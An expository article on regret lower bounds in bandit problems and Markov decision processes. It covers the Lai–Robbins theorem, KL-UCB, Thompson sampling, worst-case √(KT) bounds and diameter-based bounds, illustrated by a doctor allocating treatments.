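# Regret lower bounds and the unavoidable cost of exploration

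## Bandits, Markov decision processes and the definition of regret

Regret, in the theory of sequential decisions, is the reward an agent expects to lose because it does not know from the start which course of action is best. A regret lower bound is a theorem that no agent can reduce this loss below a certain amount, whatever its method and however much computing it does. The subject grew out of the statistics of medical trials but now belongs at least as much to computer science. Computer scientists use the same mathematics to study how to choose which advertisement to show a visitor and how programs learn by trial and error.

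### A doctor with two treatments

Suppose a doctor has two treatments for an illness and does not know which works better. The doctor gives one patient a treatment and sees whether the patient recovers before choosing a treatment for the next. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017) introduce the field with this example in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, and most of the theory concerns variations on it.

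The doctor never finds out how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Suppose each treatment has been given to five patients, and the first cured three while the second cured two. This is only weak evidence that the first is better. If the doctor now gives everybody the first treatment, they will learn nothing more about the second, which may be the better one. But if the doctor keeps trying the second and it is worse, some patients who would have recovered on the first will stay ill. The doctor has to divide the same patients between exploration, which is trying an option to learn about it, and exploitation, which is using the option that looks best so far.

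William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933. He argued that using a trial's early results to choose later treatments could save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment", a passage the statistician Don Berry quotes in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012). Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again with two coins of unknown bias, and judged a way of choosing between them by the average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". "One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine, and Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the phrase "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper.

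### Arms, gaps and regret

An arm is one of the options that an agent can choose repeatedly. Here each treatment is an arm, and each choice of it is a pull. A pull yields a random reward, 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, from a distribution that the agent does not know. The mean reward of arm *a*, written μ_a, is the average reward per pull in the long run, which for a treatment is its success rate. The largest mean among the arms is written μ*. The gap of arm *a*, Δ_a = μ* − μ_a, is how much less reward a pull of that arm yields on average than a pull of the best arm.

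The horizon, *T*, is the number of decisions the agent will make. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far, possibly using a random draw. Two examples are "give everyone the first treatment" and "give whichever treatment has the better record, and flip a coin if they tie". The basic model also assumes that success rates never change, that each result arrives before the next decision, and that a choice doesn't affect which actions are available later.

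If X_t is the reward at decision *t* and E stands for the expected value, the regret of a policy is

R(T) = T·μ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T].

The term T·μ* is the expected total reward from pulling the best arm every time. This comparator uses the arms' true success rates but no advance information about how individual patients will respond.

Suppose two treatments have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the horizon is 1,000 patients. A doctor who knew the rates would give everyone the better treatment and expect 600 recoveries. A policy that gives the better treatment to 900 patients and the worse one to 100 yields 900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5 = 590 expected recoveries, so its regret is 10. Equivalently, each of the 100 patients given the worse treatment adds 0.1 to the regret.

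The shortcut works for any number of arms. Every pull of arm *a* loses Δ_a on average, so the total loss is the gap times the number of pulls, added up over the arms:

R(T) = Σ_a Δ_a · E[N_a(T)],

where N_a(T) is the number of times the policy pulls arm *a* within the horizon. The expectation is there because the count itself depends on luck, since early results steer later choices. If the doctor had also tried a third treatment with a success rate of 0.2 on ten patients, it would have added 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the regret. This identity turns a question about lost reward into a question about counting. To prove that regret must be large, it is enough to prove that any sensible policy must pull the worse arms many times.

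A doctor cannot measure regret from a single trial. Among 1,000 patients with a success rate near 0.6, chance alone moves the number of recoveries by about 15 in either direction, which is more than the total regret in the example. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, therefore distinguish two comparators. One always pulls the arm with the highest mean. The other always pulls the arm that turned out to give the highest total reward on the actual draws, so it benefits from luck that no policy could have foreseen. They call the loss against the highest-mean arm "pseudo-regret". This is the quantity defined above, and most authors call it regret.

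Regret also counts the loss from every pull, so using it means deciding that losses during learning matter. A company comparing two versions of its website may accept lost sales during a test if the test is short and picks the right version. Kaufmann and Garivier treat that as a separate problem, best-arm identification, in which performance is measured by the number of observations needed to name the best arm with a given confidence. Regret is the better measure for the doctor, because the people in the trial matter as much as the people treated after it.

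### How fast regret grows

A regret of 10 averages 0.01 per patient over 1,000 patients, but 0.2 per patient over 50. The theory is mostly about how regret grows as the horizon gets longer, and two policies from Robbins show how much this growth rate can matter.

One policy keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. With coins that land heads 60 and 50 percent of the time, it leaves the better coin with probability 0.4 and the worse coin with probability 0.5 at each toss. In the long run it tosses the worse coin four ninths of the time, and this fraction never shrinks because the policy uses only the last result. Its regret is therefore about 44 heads per 1,000 tosses. Robbins showed that, with a prize of one dollar per head, the policy's long-run loss is 17.2 cents per toss for the least favourable pair of coins, whereas picking a coin at random and never changing can lose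 an average of 50 cents per toss.

The other policy tosses each coin on a fixed, increasingly sparse schedule, and on all remaining tosses picks the coin with the better average so far. Suppose one coin is scheduled for tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the other for tosses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. Over 10,000 tosses, the schedule includes about 100 tosses of the worse coin, for an expected loss of 10 when the gap is 0.1. Over a million tosses, it includes about 1,000, for an expected loss of 100. The agent also loses something when the worse coin has the better average, but Robbins proved that its loss per toss goes to zero for any two coins.

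The unavoidable regret in this example grows like the square root of *T*, so it rises tenfold when the horizon rises a hundredfold. Linear regret grows in proportion to *T*. Logarithmic regret grows like log *T*, the natural logarithm. It grows much more slowly than either, increasing by the same amount each time the horizon is multiplied by a given factor.

| Horizon T | log T (per decision) | √T (per decision) | 0.1 × T (per decision) |
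|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 (0.046) | 10 (0.1) | 10 (0.1) |
| 10,000 | 9.2 (0.0009) | 100 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.1) |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 (0.00001) | 1,000 (0.001) | 100,000 (0.1) |

With logarithmic or square-root regret, the average loss per decision approaches zero, so the agent in effect learns the right answer, which it never does with linear regret. Even logarithmic regret grows without bound, and on a fixed bandit problem it is the slowest growth a policy can achieve if it must also do well on other problems.

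O(√*T*) denotes a quantity that stays below some constant multiple of √*T*, and Ω(√*T*) denotes one that stays above some constant multiple. Lower bounds are usually stated with Ω. Both notations omit the constants, which can matter more than the growth rate at realistic horizons. For example, 1,000 × log *T* exceeds √*T* until the horizon nears 400 million.

### States, episodes and resets

In a bandit, each new patient presents the same choices. But when a doctor treats one patient over several weeks, each decision alters the patient's condition, which determines what is worth trying next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the agent picks an action, which yields a reward and leads to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Kaufmann and Garivier describe a bandit as an MDP with a single state.

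Suppose treatment lasts two weeks. Drug A relieves symptoms in the first week with probability 0.5 but leaves the patient weakened, so the second week's treatment works with probability 0.2. Drug B relieves symptoms in the first week with probability only 0.3 but leaves the patient strong enough for the second week's treatment to work with probability 0.8. If each good week counts as one point, the expected total is 0.7 for A and 1.1 for B. A doctor who considered only the first week would choose A and lose an expected 0.4 points per patient, or 20 points over 50 patients.

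So the agent has to learn which states its actions lead to as well as their immediate rewards. It may also have to act well for several steps before it reaches a state where it can learn anything useful.

Each patient in this example is an episode of *H* = 2 steps, so *K* episodes contain *T* = *K* × *H* decisions. The next patient's arrival is a reset, which returns the agent to the starting state regardless of what it did before. Regret has the same meaning as in a bandit, except that the comparator knows the transition probabilities as well as the rewards and follows the best policy in every episode. Many environments have no reset, and in some of them an agent can make errors from which it cannot recover.

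### Three kinds of lower bound

Any single bandit problem has a policy with zero regret. If the first treatment is better, giving it to everyone has zero regret, but the same policy has linear regret if the second treatment is better. A lower bound has to account for such lucky guesses, and researchers usually do this in one of three ways.

An instance-dependent bound holds on each problem and depends on that problem's gaps and distributions. It applies only to consistent policies, which excludes the lucky guesser. A policy is consistent if, on every problem in the class considered, its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of *T*, even one as small as *T*^0.001. The square-number schedule above is not consistent, because its forced pulls alone add regret on the order of √*T*.

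A worst-case bound, also called a minimax bound, limits how small any policy can make its greatest loss over the problems in the class. The lucky guesser does badly here because the class includes problems in which the guess is wrong. Robbins defined the minimum of this greatest loss over policies for two coins in 1952 and remarked that it would be interesting to know its value. A worst-case bound guarantees that every policy has some problem that is hard for it, but not that the problem at hand is hard. It is most useful where the instance-dependent bound is least informative. Kaufmann and Garivier point out that when two arms are nearly tied, the constant in front of log *T* can become so large that the instance-dependent bound is of little use at a finite horizon.

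A Bayesian bound concerns the average regret over a prior, a probability distribution, fixed before the agent sees any data, over the environments it might be in. In the 1956 version of the problem that Jacko describes, the doctor knows that the success rates are, say, 0.6 and 0.5, but not which rate belongs to which treatment. If both arrangements are equally likely, giving everyone the first treatment has an average regret of 0.05 × *T*, half its worst-case regret. Average regret can never exceed worst-case regret, so a lower bound on average regret under any prior over a class of environments is also a lower bound on worst-case regret for that class.

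A prior also determines how the agent interprets its data. Thompson worked out the probability that one treatment is better than the other when every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the formula. For the doctor whose first treatment cured three of five patients and whose second cured two of five, the probability that the second is better is 28 percent. Thompson sampling, a policy derived from this calculation, would give the next patient the second treatment with that probability. In eight simulated trials with success rates of 0.30 and 0.45, it gradually moved patients towards the better treatment.

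Thompson sampling is a good policy but generally not the best one. A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected total reward under the prior, which means it accounts for how each result can improve later decisions. Finding this policy requires solving an MDP, even though the underlying problem is a bandit, because the state is now the doctor's record of successes and failures on each treatment. For 100 patients there are about 4.6 million possible records.

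### How much evidence one pull gives

How long an agent must explore depends on how easily it can tell one reward distribution from another. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence per observation that the data came from one distribution rather than another.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a coin is fair, and it actually lands heads 60 percent of the time. A head is 1.2 times as likely from this coin as from a fair one, so it counts in favour of bias. A tail is only 0.8 times as likely, so it counts against. Taking logarithms makes the evidence from successive tosses add up. A head contributes log 1.2 = 0.182 and a tail contributes log 0.8 = −0.223, so the average per toss is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02, which is the KL divergence between the two coins. At this rate it takes about 230 tosses for the evidence to reach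 odds of 100 to 1. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.37 from a fair coin, so about 13 tosses are enough.

The divergence between two distributions depends on their order. The divergence of a fair coin from a two-headed one is infinite, because a single tail proves that the coin does not have two heads. If the coin does have two heads, each toss favors that hypothesis over a fair coin by only a factor of two, and no run of heads can completely rule out a fair coin.

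When two coins are nearly alike, the divergence between them shrinks with the square of the difference in their chances of heads. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time has a divergence from a fair coin of 0.005, a quarter of that for the 60 percent coin, so reaching the same confidence takes four times as many tosses. The doctor likewise needs many more patients to tell apart two treatments with similar success rates, and in the basic bandit problem can collect evidence about a treatment only by giving it to patients.

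## The logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how many patients a doctor must give a worse treatment before ruling it out. For any consistent policy, this number eventually grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, with a constant that depends on a KL divergence.

### The theorem

Suppose again that two treatments cure 60 and 50 percent of patients. The doctor doesn't know these rates and has to consider that the second treatment may be better and has only had bad luck so far. The hardest case to rule out is the one closest to the truth, in which the second treatment cures just over 60 percent.

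In general, the agent knows that each arm's reward distribution belongs to some class, such as all distributions on 0 and 1. Let ν_a be the true distribution of a suboptimal arm *a*. The theorem depends on the quantity

K_inf(ν_a, μ*) = the smallest KL(ν_a, ν′) over all distributions ν′ in the class with a mean above μ*.

This is the average evidence that one pull of arm *a* provides against the most plausible story in which arm *a* is the best. (Strictly it is an infimum, since there may be no closest distribution, only ever closer ones.) For every consistent policy and every suboptimal arm,

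lim inf E[N_a(T)] / log T ≥ 1 / K_inf(ν_a, μ*) as T → ∞.

The "lim inf" means that the ratio on the left may fall below the value on the right, but any shortfall must shrink to zero as *T* grows. So when *T* is very large, the policy pulls arm *a* at least about log *T* / K_inf(ν_a, μ*) times. Multiplying by the gap Δ_a and summing over the arms gives a lower bound on regret of about log *T* × Σ_a Δ_a / K_inf(ν_a, μ*).

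When rewards are 0 or 1, K_inf is the divergence between two coins,

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with *p* the success rate of the worse arm and *q* that of the best. For the doctor, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, which means about 49 patients on the worse treatment for each unit of log *T*. With a million patients, log *T* is 13.8, so the formula gives about 677 patients and a regret of about 68 recoveries. Raising the horizon from a million to a billion adds only another 338 patients and 34 recoveries.

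| Success rates | kl | Pulls of the worse arm per unit of log T | Regret per unit of log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.0204 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 and 0.55 | 0.0051 | 194 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.0444 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.0011 | 888 | 8.9 |

Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of pulls, but each pull adds half as much regret, so the total regret roughly doubles. Treatments with recovery rates of 0.9 and 0.8 are easier to tell apart than those with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, because results vary less from patient to patient when nearly everyone recovers.

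Lai and Robbins proved the theorem for families of distributions with one unknown parameter. In 1996, Burnetas and Katehakis introduced K_inf to extend it to families with several. An agent that knows less about the form of the rewards has more alternatives to rule out, which can raise the bound. Suppose an arm's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 below the best arm's. If the agent knows the standard deviation, K_inf is 0.5 and the bound is 2 pulls per unit of log *T*. If the agent doesn't know the standard deviation, it must also consider that the arm might have both a higher mean and a wider spread, which would make its low rewards less surprising. K_inf then falls to about 0.35 and the bound rises to 2.9 pulls.

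Logarithmic bounds also hold for environments with states. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) covers MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

### A proof with two problems

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, gave a proof that takes only a few lines and works for any class of distributions. It compares the actual problem with an invented one that differs only in arm *a*, which now has a distribution ν′_a with a mean above μ* and is therefore the best arm. E and E′ denote expected values in the actual and invented problems, respectively.

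Let *Z* be any number between 0 and 1 that someone could calculate from the agent's record of choices and rewards. Then

Σ_b E[N_b(T)] · KL(ν_b, ν′_b) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z]).

The left-hand side is the total evidence, on average, that the record provides for the actual problem over the invented one. Each pull of arm *b* contributes KL(ν_b, ν′_b). The agent's choices add no further evidence, because the policy chooses in the same way in both problems given the same past results.

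The right-hand side is the evidence in a single yes-or-no answer that depends on the record only through *Z*. We get this answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it falls below *Z*. The answer is "yes" with probability E[Z] in the actual problem and E′[Z] in the invented one, so it behaves like a toss of one of two coins. The inequality holds because a summary of the record cannot contain more evidence than the whole record.

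Now let *Z* be the share of pulls that go to arm *a*, which is N_a(T)/T. Every other arm has the same distribution in both problems and drops out of the sum, leaving

E[N_a(T)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ kl(p, q), where p = E[N_a(T)]/T and q = E′[N_a(T)]/T.

A consistent policy has to make *p* small and *q* close to 1, which makes kl(p, q) large. Garivier and colleagues quantify this with the inequality kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) · log(1/(1 − q)) − log 2.

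In the actual problem arm *a* is suboptimal, so consistency forces *p* towards zero. In the invented problem all the other arms are suboptimal, so consistency keeps their combined pulls below *T*^α for any α > 0 once *T* is large enough. Those pulls make up the share 1 − q, so log(1/(1 − q)) is at least (1 − α) log *T*. Since α can be arbitrarily small, the right-hand side grows at least as fast as log *T*. Dividing by KL(ν_a, ν′_a) and choosing ν′_a as close to ν_a as the class allows gives the theorem. If the class contains no distribution with a mean above μ*, there is no invented problem, K_inf is infinite by convention and the bound is void.

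### Why neglecting an arm is risky

The proof works because the agent must use the same policy in every problem. If it rarely tries an arm, its record looks nearly the same whether that arm is the worst or the best, so it will neglect the arm in both cases.

An inequality in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) puts numbers on this for a fixed horizon. If R(T) and R′(T) are the regrets of one policy on the two problems, then

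R(T) + R′(T) ≥ (T·Δ/4) · exp(−E[N_a(T)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a)).

Here Δ is the smaller of arm *a*'s gap in the actual problem and its lead over the other arms in the invented one. Suppose the first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the second cures either 50 or 70 percent. Then Δ is 0.1 and the divergence is about 0.087. Suppose also that there are a million patients, and that a policy gives the second treatment to an average of 20 of them when its cure rate is 50 percent. The policy loses 2 recoveries in that case, but at least 4,370 if the rate is 70 percent. If it instead gives the second treatment to an average of 50 patients in the first case, it loses 5 recoveries there and at least 315 in the second.

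The logarithm comes from the size of the possible mistake. Abandoning the best arm early adds regret proportional to *T*, so to keep expected regret low, the agent must do this with a probability of at most about 1/*T*. Each unit of evidence cuts the chance of error by a constant factor, so reaching 1/*T* takes about log *T* units. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, therefore compare the bandit problem to a sequence of statistical tests, each with an error probability of 1/*T*.

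The theorem would be false without the assumption of consistency, because a policy that always gives the first treatment never tries the other. A less obvious example of an inconsistent policy is one that tries each treatment on 1,000 patients and then gives everyone else whichever did better. If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, its chance of choosing wrongly is only about 3 in a million, but this chance stays the same as the horizon grows, so the policy's regret is eventually linear.

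### Policies that attain the constant

Lai and Robbins also gave a policy whose regret matches their bound as the horizon grows. It cycles through the arms and computes an upper confidence bound for each, which is the highest mean still plausible given the arm's results. As Ren and Zhang (2024) explain in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, the policy pulls that arm if its bound exceeds the average reward of the current leader, and otherwise pulls the leader.

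Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed pulling the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Maillard (2017), in *Boundary Crossing Probabilities for General Exponential Families*, traces the modern policy KL-UCB to this work, which bandit researchers had apparently forgotten.

At decision *t*, KL-UCB finds for each arm the largest value *q* that satisfies

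N_a(t) · kl(observed average of arm a, q) ≤ f(t),

where N_a(t) is the number of pulls so far and f(t) is log *t* plus a smaller term. It then pulls the arm with the largest *q*. In other words, it treats each arm as though its mean were the highest that the evidence has not yet ruled out.

Suppose that after 1,000 patients the first treatment has cured 480 of 800 and the second 100 of 200. With f(t) = log *t*, which Kaufmann and Garivier consider a safe choice in practice, the upper bounds are 0.663 and 0.629, so the next patient gets the first treatment. If the first treatment continues to cure 60 percent, its upper bound falls towards 0.6 as more patients get it. The second treatment's bound slowly rises, because log *t* grows while its number of patients stays at 200, and it is tried again shortly before patient 2,800.

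The policy attains the constant because it stops pulling a suboptimal arm after about as many pulls as the lower bound requires. Once the best arm's upper bound is close to μ*, arm *a* gets a pull only if N_a(t) · kl(μ_a, μ*) is no more than about log *t*, so N_a(T) stays near log *T* / kl(μ_a, μ*). Cappé and colleagues proved that the remaining pulls grow more slowly than log *T*, but they can still be numerous. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million patients, their theorem guarantees at most about 3,500 pulls of the worse arm, roughly five times the 677 from the leading term.

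The better-known policy UCB uses 2(p − q)² in place of kl(p, q). This makes little difference for rates near one half, but it is a poor approximation for advertisements with click rates of 5 and 4 percent. Both policies have logarithmic regret, but the leading term of Kaufmann and Garivier's regret bound for UCB corresponds to 5,000 pulls of the worse advertisement per unit of log *T*, compared with 888 for KL-UCB.

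Thompson sampling attains the constant without calculating confidence bounds. It draws a random success rate for each arm from that arm's posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it pulls each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. After *n* pulls of a worse arm, the chance that its draw exceeds μ* is roughly exp(−n · kl(μ_a, μ*)). This chance falls to 1/*T* when *n* reaches log *T* / kl(μ_a, μ*), after which the policy rarely pulls the arm.

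That argument assumes that the policy has already learned the best arm's mean. After an unlucky start, the policy might not pull the best arm for a long time. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that such starts are too rare to affect the leading term, which settled a question open since 1933. In their two-arm simulations of 10,000 decisions, Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB, both with success rates of 0.2 and 0.25 and with 0.8 and 0.9. In a ten-arm simulation of 20,000 decisions, some policies had average regret below the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula.

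### Before regret becomes logarithmic

The theorem is about the limit as *T* grows, so the formula can give absurd values at short horizons. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and only 100 patients, it gives 226 patients on the worse treatment. Up to about 630 patients, its value exceeds the number expected to get the worse treatment if the doctor flipped a coin for each patient.

Garivier and colleagues describe three phases of regret. At first the agent has too little information to tell the arms apart and pulls them about equally often, so regret grows almost linearly. The differences between the arms begin to show in a transition phase. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the agent is nearly sure which arm is best and further trials merely increase its confidence. With many arms, this phase may lie beyond any horizon that matters in practice.

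They also proved a minimum length for the linear phase. Their result covers every policy that, on every problem, pulls the best arm at least as often as random choice would. Until *T* reaches 1/(8 · K_inf), such a policy must pull a suboptimal arm at least half as often as an equal split would. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this covers only the first six patients, but for rates of 0.5 and 0.49 it covers about 625. In simulations of Thompson sampling, the linear phase seemed to last longer than this minimum.

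A separate bound, which holds under mild conditions on the policy, accounts for the number of arms. If one arm has a mean reward of 0.05 and nine have a mean reward of 0.043, the nine worse arms must together get at least 45 percent of the pulls until about decision 1,250.

Garivier and colleagues also simulated Thompson sampling on six arms with success rates of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, averaging over 500 runs. The regret grew nearly linearly at first and stayed well below the Lai–Robbins "lower bound" at every horizon they could realistically simulate. The formula for this problem is about 16.3 × log *T*, and more than half of it comes from the arm at 0.04. At 100 decisions the formula gives 75, but an agent that pulled the worst arm every time would have an expected regret of only 4.5. Choosing arms at random has lower expected regret than the formula until about 5,200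 decisions.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because consistency doesn't restrict what a policy does before some fixed time. For example, a policy that gives the first treatment to a billion patients and then switches to KL-UCB is consistent, yet it has zero regret for those billion patients if the first treatment is best. More generally, Boone and Maillard point out that the "burn-in time" before a consistent policy starts to perform well can be arbitrarily long. Kaufmann and Garivier call the belief that no policy can have regret below the formula a "wrong folk theorem". They consider the result relevant only once the horizon is so long that any reasonable policy has very probably identified the best arm.

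The proof gives a much weaker bound at ordinary horizons. To get the full constant for the doctor, the second treatment's success rate in the invented problem must be barely above 0.6. The two treatments are then nearly tied, so even a good policy gives the first one to many patients before settling on the second. With a million patients, the best compromise is an invented rate of about 0.63. If the policy gives the first treatment to about 7,200 patients in that problem, as the formula suggests, the proof guarantees only about 120 patients on the second treatment in the actual problem, instead of 677.

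Even good policies approach the formula slowly, and some do so from below. Garivier and colleagues proved a lower bound of log *T* / K_inf minus a term of order log log *T*, for policies that meet a stronger version of consistency. They point to a matching result by Honda and Takemura, who showed that a policy can save an amount of that order. Ren and Zhang give an example for bell-curve rewards, in which an upper-confidence policy's regret is at most

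Σ_a σ² · (2 log T − 3 log log T − log π + 1) / Δ_a,

apart from a remainder that vanishes as the horizon grows. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the Lai–Robbins term is 2 log *T*. If one ignores the remainder, the expression in brackets is 71 percent of the Lai–Robbins term at a million decisions and still only 82 percent at a trillion.

An agent that knows its horizon may do better still by giving up consistency. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies policies that always pull the arm with the highest score (successes + α)/(pulls + β), with α and β fixed. If both are 5, each treatment starts as though it had already cured five out of five imaginary patients. A treatment that cures two of its first five real patients then has a score of 0.7 instead of 0.4, so the doctor is less likely to abandon it.

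Such a policy can still settle permanently on the wrong arm, which makes its regret linear in the long run. Larger values of α and β make this exponentially less likely, but they also make the policy slower to drop bad arms. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, policies tuned to balance these two effects matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading policies. To see how this is possible, suppose a policy settles on the worse of two treatments in one trial out of 10,000, and the gap is 0.1. With a million patients, these failures prevent an average of 10 recoveries, in addition to those lost during early exploration, while the Lai–Robbins formula for rates of 0.6 and 0.5 gives 68. With a billion patients, the failures prevent an average of 10,000 recoveries, and the formula gives about 100.

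## The worst-case lower bound over a fixed horizon

Unlike the Lai–Robbins theorem, the worst-case bound applies at a fixed horizon. Here *K* is the number of arms, not episodes. If the number of decisions *T* is at least *K*, every policy, consistent or not, has regret of at least order √(*KT*) on some problem.

### Why regret can be both logarithmic and square-root

Suppose a doctor has ten treatments, one of which has a success rate higher than the others by Δ. Noticing a difference of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² patients per treatment, or K/Δ² in all. If the horizon is shorter than that, the doctor never finds the better treatment and loses about Δ per patient, or TΔ in total. If the horizon is longer, the doctor loses about Δ on each of the K/Δ² patients needed for learning, which comes to K/Δ. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

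| Gap Δ | Patients needed to find the best treatment | Rough loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.032 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 111 | 33 |

The loss is greatest at an intermediate gap of √(K/T), where it is √(KT). A gap of 0.001 hardly matters, even though the doctor can't detect it in time, while a gap of 0.3 matters a great deal but the doctor soon detects it.

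To maximize the doctor's regret, an adversary would therefore choose a different gap for each horizon, such as 0.032 for 10,000 patients and 0.003 for a million. Because the hardest problem changes with the horizon, the square-root curve does not describe the regret on any single problem. If the gap stays at 0.032 while the horizon grows, a good policy's regret eventually grows logarithmically, as in the previous section.

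### The proof for K arms

Garivier and colleagues give a short version of a proof by Peter Auer and colleagues. It begins with a problem in which all *K* treatments cure exactly half of the patients. The pulls add up to *T*, so at least one arm, *k*, gets no more than T/K of them on average. The proof then invents a second problem in which arm *k* has a success rate of 1/2 + ε and nothing else changes. Every pull of another arm now loses ε, so the regret is

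R′(T) = ε · (T − E′[N_k(T)]).

To keep this small, the policy would have to pull arm *k* much more often in the invented problem than in the original one. The change-of-measure inequality behind the Lai–Robbins theorem limits how far its behaviour can differ:

E[N_k(T)] · kl(1/2, 1/2 + ε) ≥ kl(E[N_k(T)]/T, E′[N_k(T)]/T).

On the left are at most T/K pulls, each of which gives ½ log(1/(1 − 4ε²)) units of evidence, or about 2ε² when ε is small. For the right-hand side, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Together these limit arm *k*'s share of the pulls in the invented problem, and so

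R′(T) ≥ T·ε · (1 − 1/K − ½ √((T/K) · log(1/(1 − 4ε²)))).

Setting ε to a quarter of √(K/T), or to 1/4 if there are fewer decisions than arms, gives the worst-case bound:

largest regret over all problems ≥ (1/20) · min(√(KT), T).

For ten treatments and 10,000 patients, √(KT) is 316 and the bound is about 16 lost recoveries. Garivier and colleagues note that 1/20 can be improved to 1/8, which raises the bound to 40. Choosing the best ε for these numbers raises it to 64. With that ε, nine treatments cure 50 percent of patients and one cures 51.4 percent. An equal share of 1,000 patients provides only about 0.4 units of evidence on the better treatment, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The proof shows that at least one treatment would go to no more than 55 percent of patients even if it were the better one. At least 4,500 patients would then get a worse treatment, which accounts for the 64 lost recoveries.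 A doctor who chose treatments at random would lose 128.

A policy called MOSS matches the order of this bound. It is a variant of UCB that adds less to an arm's average as the arm's pulls approach an equal share, T/K, and nothing after that. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that its regret is at most a constant times

min{√(KT), (K/Δ) · log(TΔ²/K)},

where Δ is the smallest gap. So one policy can have both kinds of guarantee. With ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, the two terms are 316 and 230 at 10,000 decisions, and 3,162 and 691 at a million. The comparable worst-case guarantee for ordinary UCB is larger by a factor of about √(log T).

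### States, actions and diameter

In an environment with states, the loss also depends on how long the agent takes to get from one state to another. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by the diameter, *D*. For each pair of states, they calculate the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one to the other. The diameter is the largest of these numbers.

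The theorem covers an agent that acts for *T* steps without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For any policy, there is an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions per state and diameter *D* on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). The theorem requires at least ten states and ten actions, a horizon of at least *DSA*, and a diameter that is not too small for the number of states. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the bound is 671.

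*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) uses a two-state example to show what the diameter contributes to the bound. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness is either in remission, which scores 1 point per week, or ill, which scores 0. When the patient is ill, every drug brings remission with probability 0.1 per week. During remission, the illness returns with probability 0.1 per week on every drug except one, which reduces this to 0.09. The patient spends 50 percent of the time in remission on an ordinary drug and 52.6 percent on the best one.

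Now suppose all three probabilities are ten times smaller, so the diameter rises from 10 weeks to 100. The patient still spends 50 or 52.6 percent of the time in remission, so the gap is the same. But the doctor sees only a tenth as many relapses and needs about ten times as many weeks to identify the best drug. The time needed is thus proportional to *D*, as it was to *K* in the bandit, and both enter the bound under the square root. To get *S* states, one can join *S*/2 copies of this system. The agent must then find the best of *A* actions separately in each copy, so *DSA* takes the place of *K*.

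For some years it was unclear whether the right factor was √D or *D*. In 2009 Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari published a lower bound of order D√(SAT), using a quantity closely related to the diameter. Osband and Van Roy pointed out that the bound had no valid proof and argued that the published sketch counted some losses twice. In the example, a patient can lose about *D* weeks of health to a relapse. The sketch counts that full loss for every week in which the doctor picks a wrong drug, but the loss already includes the weeks of illness after a relapse. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate was √(DSAT), apart from logarithms.

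The policies of the time had much weaker guarantees. Jaksch and colleagues had proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their policy, UCRL2, is at most 34 · DS√(AT · log(T/δ)). With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, this bound is larger than the total reward available for any horizon shorter than about 12 billion steps.

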